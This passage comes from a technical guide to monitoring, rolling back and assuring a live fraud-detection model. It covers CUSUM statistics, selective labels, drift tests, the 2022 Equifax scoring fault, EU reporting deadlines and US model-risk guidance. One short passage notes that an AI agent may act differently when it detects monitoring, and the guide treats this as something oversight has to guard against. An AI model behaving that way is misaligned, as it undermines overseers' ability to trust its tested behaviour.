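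The threshold determines how often the test gives a false alarm. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that a threshold of h gives an average of at least eʰ observations between false alarms. The firm handles 129.6 million payments in 30 days, so a threshold of ln(129,600,000), or about 18.7, limits false alarms to an average of one a month.

The time to detect a real change depends on D, the average evidence each payment adds after the change. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

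D = 0.015 × ln(0.015 ÷ 0.01) + 0.985 × ln(0.985 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0011

payments needed ≈ 18.7 ÷ D ≈ 17,000

At 50 payments a second, that takes just under six minutes. The fault causes about 85 extra declines in that time and costs about $425.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) presents this delay formula as a limit that applies as false alarms become very rare. The formula is cautious here, because a threshold of 18.7 would in practice give far fewer than one false alarm a month. If the firm set the threshold by simulation instead, it could probably detect the same rise within about 10,000 payments.

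The choice of p₁ also affects how quickly the test detects a rise. With the threshold at 18.7, the test above takes about 20 minutes to detect a rise to 1.3%, and nearly three hours for a rise to 1.2%. A second CUSUM with p₁ set to 1.2% would detect the smaller rise in about half an hour. Running both takes little extra computation but adds another source of false alarms.

### The same test on fraud reports

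CUSUM works for any yes-or-no result. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version that hospitals can use to detect a rise in the share of patients who have a bad outcome within a set number of days. Fraud monitoring has a similar delay, since the firm has to wait before it can count a payment as good.

For a rise in fraud from 0.2% to 0.25% of payments, D is 0.000058, so the test needs about 322,000 labelled payments, assuming for now that every payment gets a label. The firm handles that many in under two hours, but the labels arrive 30 to 90 days later. If the model missed all the extra fraud, the firm would lose less than $10,000 in those two hours and $3.9 million in the first 30 days of waiting.

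*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that the delay exists because cardholders have to notice a charge and dispute it with their bank. It also proposes using partly mature data, meaning recent payments for which only some of the labels have arrived. Suppose fraud reports arrive evenly between day 30 and day 90, so a quarter are in by day 45. The firm can compare the share of recent payments reported as fraud within 45 days with the same share for earlier payments. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.0625% takes about 1.3 million payments, or seven hours of traffic, so the firm would have its answer around day 45 instead of day 90.

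This comparison assumes that reports keep arriving at the same speed. If one large bank started sending its reports two weeks earlier, fraud would appear to rise even if it had not. The firm should therefore compare results by bank before acting on them.

### When payments depend on one another

The figures of 17,000 and 322,000 payments assume that results are independent of each other. As with the automatic stop, this assumption is too optimistic, because declines and frauds often come in groups.

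Suppose every refused shopper tries once more and the model refuses the second attempt too. Declines then come in pairs, and each pair provides only as much evidence as one independent decline. To keep the same protection against false alarms, the firm must double the threshold, so it needs about 34,000 payments, or 11 minutes, to detect the rise to 1.5%. If it instead kept a threshold calibrated on simulated independent payments to give exactly one false alarm a month, it would get a false alarm about every four hours. Similarly, if each stolen card produced two frauds, the fraud test would need about 644,000 labelled payments.

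Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) note in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that many studies have shown that control charts designed for independent data can be seriously misleading when the data are correlated over time.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored a system that corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar data. In theory, the monitor had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm if the order of the data carried no information. Under that assumption, at most about 7 of the 135 runs on real data would be expected to have an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data that met the assumption, at most 1 run in 60 had one.

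Some of the 135 alarms may have been correct, because real data do change. But when the researchers ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs raised a false alarm. The system adjusted itself as it ran, which made its errors depend on one another. Each alarm also made the system adapt faster, and during one disturbance in the weather data this made its error 12 times as large as without the monitor.

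The example firm can reduce the problem by counting each card only once a day and comparing declines with the normal rate for that hour of the week. It should then set the threshold from several quiet months of past data, as with the automatic stop.

### Payments that never get a label

The lack of labels for declined payments limits monitoring as well as replay tests. This problem, called selective labels, is worse than delay because waiting doesn't supply the missing labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that if a firm counts every declined payment as fraud, it trains the next model on the current model's mistakes.

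Selective labels also make fraud reports hard to interpret. Suppose missed fraud rises from 4,320 to 5,400 payments a day. Thieves may be making 25% more attempts while the model still catches half. Or they may have found a weakness, and the model still stops 4,320 fraudulent payments a day but catches only 44% of the total. The firm needs a better model only in the second case, and it can't tell the two apart without knowing how many of the payments it declined were fraudulent.

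The remedy is to keep approving a small random share of the payments the model would decline, as in the tests of a new model. A 1% share is 432 payments a day, at a net cost of about $650 a day if one in ten is fraudulent. One day's sample gives the fraud rate among declines to within about 3 percentage points, and a month's sample gives it to within about half a point.

The firm can get most of these labels early by phoning the cardholders. At three minutes each, 432 calls a day take about 22 hours of work, which costs another $650 at $30 an hour. Some cardholders won't answer or will forget a purchase, but the firm would have a usable estimate the next day instead of a month or more later.

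*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) says many e-commerce firms approve a fixed share of transactions in this way, and warns that deliberately letting fraud through is expensive. The cost is modest at the example firm because nine in ten of the transactions it declines are legitimate. If nine in ten were fraudulent, the same sample would cost about $23,000 a day.

The firm should make the random choice once per card per day. If it made a new choice for every attempt, a thief who tried a card 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one payment through.

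Choosing payments to investigate purely at random is a poor way to find fraud, since most payments are genuine, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) argues that no working system could rely on this method alone. But investigating only the most suspicious cases can teach a model the wrong pattern, according to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims. It recommends choosing claims at random with a probability proportional to their predicted risk, so that investigators see mostly suspicious claims and a few that look harmless.

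### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

Several methods estimate how well a model is doing without current labels. The simplest adds up the model's own probabilities. If the model assigns a 0.1% chance of fraud to each of 1,000 approved payments, the estimate is one fraud. Solozobov notes that this approach is circular, because the estimate depends on the probabilities being right, and they become wrong when fraud changes.

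Another method reweights past results to match the current mix of cases. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of foreign-card payments and 0.5% of domestic ones. If foreign cards grow from 10% to 20% of payments, the firm can estimate that the overall error rate has risen from 0.65% to 0.8%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method usually assumes the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed. In the example, the error rates for foreign and domestic cards must each stay the same.

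*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and Mobarak I., 2026) improves on the simple method with MOVAL, a tool that corrects a model's overconfidence separately for each class. This matters when one class, such as fraud, is rare. The paper reports better estimates than earlier methods on several performance measures, including accuracy.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at JPMorgan (2024) train a second model to predict which cases the main model is likely to get wrong, and raise an alarm when the share of those cases grows too much. They tested this on models that predicted people's incomes from US census data, applying each state's model to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average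 predicted error detected 1% of the harmful changes.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model doesn't start to flag more cases that the main model gets right. Even when this assumption holds, new fraud that neither model detects raises no alarm. A firm could reasonably investigate an alarm from this method, but because the method misses half of the harmful changes, the absence of an alarm is not reassuring.

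### Newer tests that use labels

Once labels arrive, newer tests can help the firm decide what has gone wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only when it cannot adjust. It also compares evidence from the inputs alone with evidence that includes the labels. If only the latter shows a change, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably shifted. The monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it belongs to the same family of methods as the one that raised an alarm in all 135 of Han and Qu's runs, so a firm should try it on its own past data first.

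*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates changes in the number of events from changes in the quality of a model's scores. When interest rates fall, many borrowers pay off their mortgages early to get a cheaper loan. A model may then predict too few early repayments but still rank borrowers correctly by how likely they are to repay early. Xu's method takes each month's number of repayments as given and tests only whether the loans that ended were the ones with higher scores. If the scores are still good enough, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, assuming that loans within a month are otherwise independent.

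Xu tested the method on American mortgages from 2016 to 2025, with one model retrained every year and another left unchanged. For both models, the monitor for the number of repayments raised an alarm in January 2018, but the test of the scores never did. A more sensitive rule, which allows more false alarms, signalled in April 2018 that the unchanged model's scores had weakened.

The example firm could use the same distinction. If fraud doubles everywhere but the riskiest payments still have the highest scores, the firm can correct the probabilities without building a new model. If the scores no longer separate fraud from genuine payments, the firm needs new features or new training data.

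### Five hundred monitors

A firm with many features, countries and merchants can easily end up with 500 monitors. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, the expected number is

500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day

If the monitors are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, which works out to two or three days a year. If a real fault occurs once a week and triggers one alarm, only 1 alarm in 36 is real. People soon stop reading such alarms, and unread warnings don't help, as Knight Capital found with its 97 emails.

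To get only one false alarm a month from all 500 monitors together, the firm has to limit each monitor to one every 500 months on average. CUSUM can meet this limit with little extra delay. The threshold rises by ln(500), from 18.7 to 24.9, and the time to detect a rise in the decline rate to 1.5% goes from just under six minutes to about seven and a half.

That calculation applies when each monitor covers all the traffic. If the firm monitors 500 equally large merchants separately, each has only one payment every ten seconds. Limiting false alarms to one a month across all of them requires a threshold of only 18.7, but the same rise still takes about two days to detect. Merchant monitors are therefore better at finding large faults, such as the model refusing every customer of an airline.

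Real alarms also come in groups, because one broken input can set off dozens of monitors. The firm should combine alarms that share a data source and start within a few minutes of each other. It can send an urgent message when losses are growing by the minute and leave slow drift for a daily report.

An uncertain alarm should usually go to a person before it triggers a change to the model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* tested a policy that could alert someone, retrain the model, or restore an old one when labels arrived late. Over 30 runs on one data stream, this policy retrained the model 60 times before the planned change in the data began, compared with 510 times for a policy with fewer choices. Not all of these retrainings were mistakes, since the data were already drifting a little.

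### What practitioners lack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

The participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked how to set a baseline for normal performance, how far a system could depart from it before someone had to act, and what to do after an alarm. They also lacked good sets of correct answers for checking a system's outputs, and struggled to detect drift and to collect logs from systems spread over many computers. Some organisations could not afford thorough monitoring or find qualified staff.

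The report records what people told NIST and does not measure how common each problem is. It also concentrates on generative AI, such as systems that write text. A payment company has one advantage because it eventually receives fraud reports, while a firm whose system writes to customers may never learn whether a message was right.

NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question. A firm running a live system can base the interval on how much money it is willing to lose between checks. The fault that declines 5% of good payments costs the example firm $45,000 an hour, so if the firm checks its decline rate hourly, it could lose that much before noticing.

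### What monitoring agents adds

An agent takes a series of actions, so the firm has to monitor the whole series. For its complaints agent, the example firm could track the number of steps per complaint, repeated attempts at the same action, refunds per complaint, and requests that the gate blocks. It also needs to give each complaint one identifier that appears in every system's logs, so that staff can connect a wrong refund to the order the agent looked up three steps earlier.

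Complaints are an even weaker signal here because a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to mention it, so the firm has to audit a sample. Suppose auditors check 100 refunds a day and want to detect a rise in wrong refunds from 2% to 3%, with one false alarm a month. By the CUSUM formula, they need about 3,600 audits, which take 36 days. At 500 audits a day, detection takes about nine days but requires three or four full-time auditors.

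Many firms use a second language model as a judge to check more cases. The judge can drift too, such as when its supplier updates it, which changes the agent's scores even though the agent's work has not changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes monitoring the judge separately on a stream of reference cases, called anchors. In tests on two datasets, this method gave false alarms in about 3% of runs without drift, while a common rolling test gave them in 75% of such runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. The new method detected between 83% and 100% of the changes in the judge.

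Checking text while a model writes it is harder. Itkin tested detectors that look for the start of a hallucination, at a setting that allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The best detectors caught fewer than a third of hallucinations at the start, and took 11 to 13 tokens to react to those. By then, a customer reading along would have seen the false statement. It is safer to hold the whole message for a minute, as suggested earlier, and check it before sending.

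Agents can also change without any action by the firm. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. The firm should log the model version with every action and run the same set of sandbox tasks several times each day.

Finally, an agent may act differently when it detects that someone is monitoring it. Rao and colleagues list this as an obstacle to security monitoring. The firm should therefore compare the agent's results in the sandbox with audits of its real work.

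## Stopping, reversing and reporting a failure

When an alarm is real, the firm has to stop the wrong decisions and then correct those that have already taken effect, which usually takes longer. If a fault declines 5% of good payments for ten minutes, finding and compensating everyone affected could take weeks.

A firm can often repair a batch fault by running the job again, sometimes even after people have acted on the results. A retailer that discovers on Tuesday that Monday's sales forecast was wrong can produce a new one and change any orders its suppliers haven't shipped.

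Rerunning a live decision gives the right answer too late. By the time the example firm learns that it should have approved a payment, the shop has cancelled the order and the shopper may have bought the item elsewhere. The firm can't then put the payment through, because a shopper who has since used another card would pay twice.

### Contain the fault, then look for the cause

The firm should switch to its fallback, a simple rule, as soon as it has good reason to suspect the model, unless an automatic stop has already done so. The faulty model costs an extra $750 a minute, while the rule costs only $18 a minute more than a healthy model. If the diagnosis takes half an hour, leaving the model on costs $22,500 and using the rule costs $540.

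The engineers also need to pause anything that acts on the model's output, such as a nightly retraining job that would learn from the wrong declines. Before they restart a server, they should save its logs and settings, since a restart can erase the evidence. One person should lead the response and write down when each thing happened.

The next step is usually a rollback to an earlier version. Knight Capital's rollback made its losses worse, so a firm needs evidence that the version it restores works. That version should date from before the first wrong decision, which may have come well before the first alarm. Engineers can test it by running saved payments with known correct results through both the live feature programs and the model. If a fault affects 5% of good payments, a test on 100 of them will miss it less than 1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects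 one payment in 1,000, they need about 3,000 test payments.

If the test succeeds, the engineers check that every server has the same version and return traffic to the model in steps.

### What the log has to contain

The firm can correct past decisions only if it recorded enough about them at the time.

| What to record | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|
| Payment number and exact time | To find every decision made during the fault |
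| Inputs as the model received them, with the age of each | To tell a data fault from a model fault |
| Versions of the model, feature programs and rules | To repeat the decision exactly |
| Score and threshold | To see which decisions a small error could have changed |
| Action, and whether the model, the fallback or a person chose it | To separate the faulty decisions from the rest |
| Messages sent to other firms | To know who needs a correction |

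At 2 kilobytes per payment, the example firm's log would grow by about 8.6 gigabytes a day, or 3 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The firm should keep the log on a separate system where the model's software can add records but not change them. Because the log contains personal data, the firm also needs to set a date for deleting old records.

Scattered records make correction much harder. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Equifax, the American credit bureau, had to piece together the results of customers' earlier disputes from several systems. The Bureau's 2025 order requires Equifax to keep a single record of each dispute, available for three years, that staff can search and export in bulk. The Bureau also found that Equifax sometimes deleted disputed information without keeping any record of it, so nothing prevented the same wrong information from returning.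 A firm that corrects a record should note what it removed and why.

For an agent, the log also has to include the agent's instructions, each tool call and each reply. Even with this log, a replay may not produce the same actions, so staff have to check each refund against the order and the refund rules.

### Replaying the ten minutes

The example firm processes 30,000 payments in ten minutes. It would normally decline 300 of them, and the fault adds 1,500, so the log contains about 1,800 declines. The firm cannot tell from an individual record whether the decline was normal or caused by the fault.

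The engineers first replay the logged inputs through the faulty version. They should get the same 1,800 declines. If they don't, the log is missing something and they can't rely on the rest of the exercise.

The engineers then replay the payments through the correct version. Because a broken feature caused this fault, the logged inputs contain wrong values, and a good model would repeat many of the mistakes if it used them. The engineers must recalculate the feature from the events that had arrived by the time of each payment. With the right values, the model still declines 300 payments and approves the other 1,500.

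The replay finds only the decisions that the fault changed, so it does not identify the model's ordinary mistakes. About 270 of the remaining 300 declines also blocked genuine payments, but a correct version of the model would have declined them too.

The engineers should replay all 30,000 payments, not just the declines, because a broken feature can also cause wrong approvals. They should also work backwards from the first alarm until the two versions have agreed for at least a full day, because a fault that began on one server or in one country may have gone unnoticed for hours.

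### Which customers the firm can make whole

Suppose that each of the 1,500 wrong declines affected a different shopper, and that 900 of them paid with another card.

| What happened next | Shoppers | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid with another card | 900 | Remove the refusal from the card's history |
| Left, and the item is still on sale | 450 | Ask the shop to invite them back |
| Left, and the item has sold out or become more expensive | 150 | Pay any price difference |

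The first group has lost only a little time, but the firm should still remove the refusals for all 1,500, because a model that counts recent refusals would otherwise keep declining these cards after the rollback. The firm should also exclude the wrong refusals from its training data.

Some of the second group will already have bought from a competitor. The firm can't get anyone in the third group a seat at a sold-out concert, whatever it pays. The shops lost up to 600 sales worth $36,000. If they keep 20% of each sale as profit, the firm could compensate them by paying $7,200.

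The payment firm may not have the shoppers' email addresses, but the shops usually do. The firm should therefore send each shop a list of its affected orders the same day, with a short explanation and a message the shop can forward. If the firm waited for a full diagnosis, more of the 450 shoppers would buy elsewhere.

The loss from a wrong approval depends on whether the goods or money have already gone. A shop can cancel a fraudulent order that hasn't shipped. After it ships, the cardholder can still get a refund, but the shop, the firm or a bank has to bear the loss. If the firm has paid a thief, it can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but this works only if some is left in the account.

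### Equifax's wrong scores

Equifax stopped, measured and partly corrected a much larger fault in 2022. A code change on 17 March had made one of its servers calculate some features from a fixed date. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in its order that Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring server.

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). The two fixes explain why published accounts disagree about when the fault ended. The fault lasted 22 days, 17 of them after the investigation began. If the investigators could see on 22 March that the code had changed five days earlier, restoring the old code at once would probably have prevented most of the harm.

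The wrong scores reached lenders and insurers as people applied for loans and policies. Some lenders had bought the underlying features to calculate their own scores, which could also be wrong, so Equifax had to send out corrected features as well as corrected scores.

To find the affected people, Equifax compared the scores it had sent with scores it simulated after correcting the fault, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). This is the same kind of replay as the example firm's. The results depend on what one counts:

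- About 12% of Equifax's credit reports from the period may have been affected, as Freddie Mac (2022), which buys home loans from lenders, told investors.
- More than 600,000 people, as mentioned earlier, had scores at least 10 points too low.
- About four million people had a score or feature that differed at all from the correct value and that Equifax reported to another company.

Equifax said in August 2022 that fewer than 300,000 people had a credit score shift of 25 points or more. That is about twice the 139,000 in the Bureau's order, perhaps because Equifax's figure includes scores that rose. The law firm DiCello Levitt's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting* describes all four million scores as lowered. But the settlement covers any difference in score, so the number lowered is probably smaller.

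When Equifax counted about 51,000 people in Pennsylvania with lower scores, its replay also left out "soft" inquiries, which don't appear on a person's credit report. A firm's search for affected decisions should cover every product that used the faulty server.

#### Telling people and correcting the loans

Lenders first heard about the fault around 20 May, six weeks after the fix, according to an unnamed industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). The source said Equifax was not notifying consumers at that time. In August, Equifax advised people who thought the fault had affected a decision to contact their lender. But an applicant who got a slightly worse interest rate had no obvious reason to suspect a coding error.

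Existing loans were the easiest to correct. Fannie Mae, another large buyer of home loans, told lenders in a letter, *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), that it would recalculate its price adjustments from the corrected scores. It did not require lenders to reconsider their approvals, and a loan approved on a wrong score remained eligible for purchase.

Equifax offered to repay lenders and insurers that gave customers the rates they should have had. Dozens of them did, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). This helped people who had a loan or policy to adjust, but not applicants whom lenders had refused, who may have lost a house or car to another buyer.

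#### What regulators ordered

Equifax settled with Pennsylvania for $485,000 in March 2024. It agreed to review any code that could reasonably be expected to harm credit scores before releasing it, to train its developers, and to keep repaying lenders that applied by the end of 2024 for corrections to Pennsylvanians' loans. New York obtained $725,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Equifax must also check its customers' error reports at least once a week, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*. Weekly checks could shorten a fault like this one, since lenders may notice odd scores before Equifax does.

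In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Equifax $15 million for the wrong scores and for years of failures in handling disputes. Its order requires Equifax to review important system changes before making them and to monitor the results of every change. The order did not require Equifax to compensate the people whose scores were wrong.

That compensation may come from a class action. A federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The final hearing is on 22 January 2027. Equifax denies breaking the law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

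The plaintiffs estimate payments of $95 to $280 per claimant. The lawyers may ask for a third of the fund, which would leave about $65 million after other costs. At that level, the estimate implies that only about 6% to 17% of the four million will claim. Every claimant will receive the same amount, whether the error moved their score by one point or lost them a mortgage. With an earlier, direct correction, each payment could have matched the harm.

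### Reporting deadlines

A firm may have to report a failure to an authority before knowing the cause. Three EU laws set the main deadlines for the kinds of failure discussed here.

| Law | Who reports what | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms, major technology incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
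| GDPR | Businesses responsible for personal data, breaches likely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware, or less in the gravest cases |

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. If the example financial firm learned of a fault at 2 p.m. and classified it as major at 4 p.m., its first report would be due by 8 p.m. If it took more than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, the report would be due four hours after it did so. The firm would then have 72 hours to send an intermediate report and another month to send a final one. The ten-minute fault would probably be too small to report, since the usual thresholds include two hours of downtime for an important service and €100,000 in losses.

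An agent that deletes customer records or emails them to the wrong person may well cause a data breach under the GDPR, but a wrong decline is not normally a breach.

Under Article 73, the reporting deadline falls to ten days if someone has died and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The duty to report covers only high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In practice, the reporting duty should start when those rules do. Older guides, such as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, give August 2026 as the start date.

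The example firm's checkout model probably falls outside Article 73 because it detects fraud. For AI in financial services, only incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, require an extra report under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A bank whose own scoring model made an error like Equifax's might therefore have to report it under DORA but not under the AI Act.

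The European Commission's draft form for these reports, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate questions on when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. At Equifax, the first two dates were days apart. The person leading the response should record each date at the time, because the deadlines run from when the company became aware and an authority may ask for proof.

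## Showing that a system is safe enough to run

Someone has to decide whether a live system is fit to run, both before it starts and after any serious failure. An assurance case sets out the grounds for that decision. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, describes it as an argument that uses evidence about a system's design, development and tested behaviour to justify a claim about the system. Many standards list only the evidence a firm must produce, but an assurance case must also explain why that evidence is enough.

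Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*, and new British defence, nuclear and rail systems now need one before they can enter service. The conditions of use matter as much as the safety claim, because evidence from one setting may not apply in another. The claim also has to be more specific than "the model is safe", so that some result could contradict it.

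### A short case for the checkout

The example firm could claim that, in at least 95% of cases, a fault in its checkout model or data will cost less than $1.2 million before the firm stops it.

Every wrong decision at the checkout is either a wrong decline or a wrong approval. A fault that changes the number of declines will trigger the automatic stop. A fault that leaves the number unchanged but declines more of the wrong payments lets more fraud through and lowers the share of declined payments that are fraudulent, which is normally 10%. The firm can detect this drop from its daily calls to cardholders about the 432 payments it would have declined but approves at random.

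| Fault | What detects it | Average time to stop | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of good payments declined | Five-minute count of declines | 70 seconds | $880 |
| Declines rise from 1% to 1.3% | Hourly count of declines | 52 minutes | $2,300 |
| Every payment approved | Lower limit on declines | 2 minutes | $90 |
| Share of fraud caught falls from 50% to 40% | Calls to cardholders | 13 days | $730,000 |

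In the last row, the share of fraud among declined payments falls from 10% to 8%. With a CUSUM test set to give one false alarm a year, the firm needs about

ln(432 × 365) ÷ [0.08 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.10) + 0.92 × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.90)] ≈ 5,050 calls

Detecting the fault takes 12 days, and reaching the last cardholders takes another day. The fault costs about $56,000 a day. In about one case in 20, detection would by chance take more than three weeks, and the $1.2 million figure is the cost of a delay that long.

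A smaller fault can cost more in total. If the share of fraud caught fell only to 45%, the firm would lose half as much each day but take about seven weeks to notice, losing $1.4 million in total. Halving the size of a fault roughly quadruples the evidence needed to detect it, so the total loss doubles. No claim of this kind can cover faults of every size, and this one must exclude those that lower the share of fraud caught by less than ten percentage points.

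The evidence for the first three rows comes from drills in which engineers feed recorded payments with broken features into a copy of the system and time how long it takes to stop. The case should also include results from testing the stop on past counts. For the last row, the firm needs records showing that staff completed the calls. All four rows depend on the simple rule used as the fallback, so the case also needs that rule's daily results.

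The conditions of use are the current model, features and threshold, the countries and types of merchant in the tests, average traffic of no more than 50 payments a second, a working fallback and 432 completed calls a day. The firm's managers still have to decide whether they can accept a loss of $1.2 million, about what the firm gains from 18 days of deciding live. If not, doubling the number of calls would roughly halve the loss, at a cost of about $1,300 a day.

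### How much a clean record proves

Firms often support a claim with a run of decisions that contained no failures. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the firm therefore needs 3 million decisions in a row without a failure. At 50 payments a second, that is under 17 hours of traffic. A single failure in the run would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million.

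Traffic is easy to collect, but the decisions also have to be checked for errors. Software can check 3 million payments for late answers or missing values. If a person has to judge each decision for three minutes, the work takes 150,000 hours and costs $4.5 million at $30 an hour. Checking 3,000 decisions is more realistic and would take 150 hours. If reviewers found no errors, however, this would show only that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, which could still mean up to 4,320 wrong decisions a day at full traffic. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises to one in 800.

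A firm should therefore use this method for failures that software can recognise, and rely on limits for the rest. For example, a daily cap on payouts restricts the loss even if nobody knows the error rate.

The formula also assumes that future decisions will resemble past ones. Seventeen hours of traffic from a Tuesday include no Saturday night or Christmas rush, and thieves look for methods that are new to the model. If one payment in 1,000 comes from a newly added country, 3 million payments include only 3,000 from there, so the bound on that country's failure rate is one in 1,000. Failures also often come in groups, so 3 million payments may amount to far fewer than 3 million independent trials.

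Knight Capital's servers carried the faulty Power Peg code for seven years without harm because nothing switched it on. However many orders the servers handled correctly in those years, they were no evidence of what the code would do once it was switched on. Each new model version also needs its own evidence. If the firm releases one every week, each version makes about 30 million decisions, which can at best show that its failure rate is below one in 10 million.

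### When approval should lapse

Yearly validation can work for a batch model because people can check each night's results before using them. If the example firm released a new live model every week but validated only once a year, 51 of 52 versions would run without validation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines controlled by learned models, says that certification from a single snapshot before deployment is poorly suited to systems whose models, data and surroundings change.

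Redoing all the safety evidence each week would be too slow. But the safety argument links each piece of evidence to the part of the system it depends on, so the firm can decide in advance which events suspend approval and what it must do to restore it.

| Event | What to renew |
|---|---|
| New model, feature definition or threshold | Replay, shadow test, canary release and drills |
| New country or type of merchant | Test results for that group |
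| Traffic above the stated level | Load test and cost estimates |
| Change to the fallback | Fallback test and drills |
| Too few completed calls | The calls, and the estimate of fraud caught |
| A loss above the claimed maximum, or a fault the argument left out | The whole case |

The firm can use the canary release to decide whether to approve a new model, while the current model handles the rest of the traffic. If an event undermines the current model's approval, the firm should switch to the fallback or an earlier approved version. Approval should also expire, perhaps after three months, because fraud patterns can change without any of the listed events occurring.

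### The 2026 guidance for American banks

American banks have had guidance on approving models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, validation involves checking whether a model's design, assumptions and data are sound, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Ongoing monitoring is then used to check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

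Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes this impossible, the guidance recommends telling the people involved about the model's limitations and considering controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. It sets no fixed interval for repeating the validation; the timing depends on the model's purpose and how often the model changes. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed.

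The guidance is not binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", as well as fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If the example firm were a large bank, the guidance would cover its fraud model but not its complaints agent, and probably not the simple rule that takes over when the model stops. An assurance case for the whole system should include both the agent and the rule, because the agent can send money by itself and the rule would decide every payment during an outage.

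The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the old framework suited language models badly, but that removing it without a replacement creates a risk. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule in practice. Banks may therefore doubt how voluntary the new guidance is.

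The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. That request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Meanwhile, examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine bank examinations by June (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A week later, state attorneys general urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress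 that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

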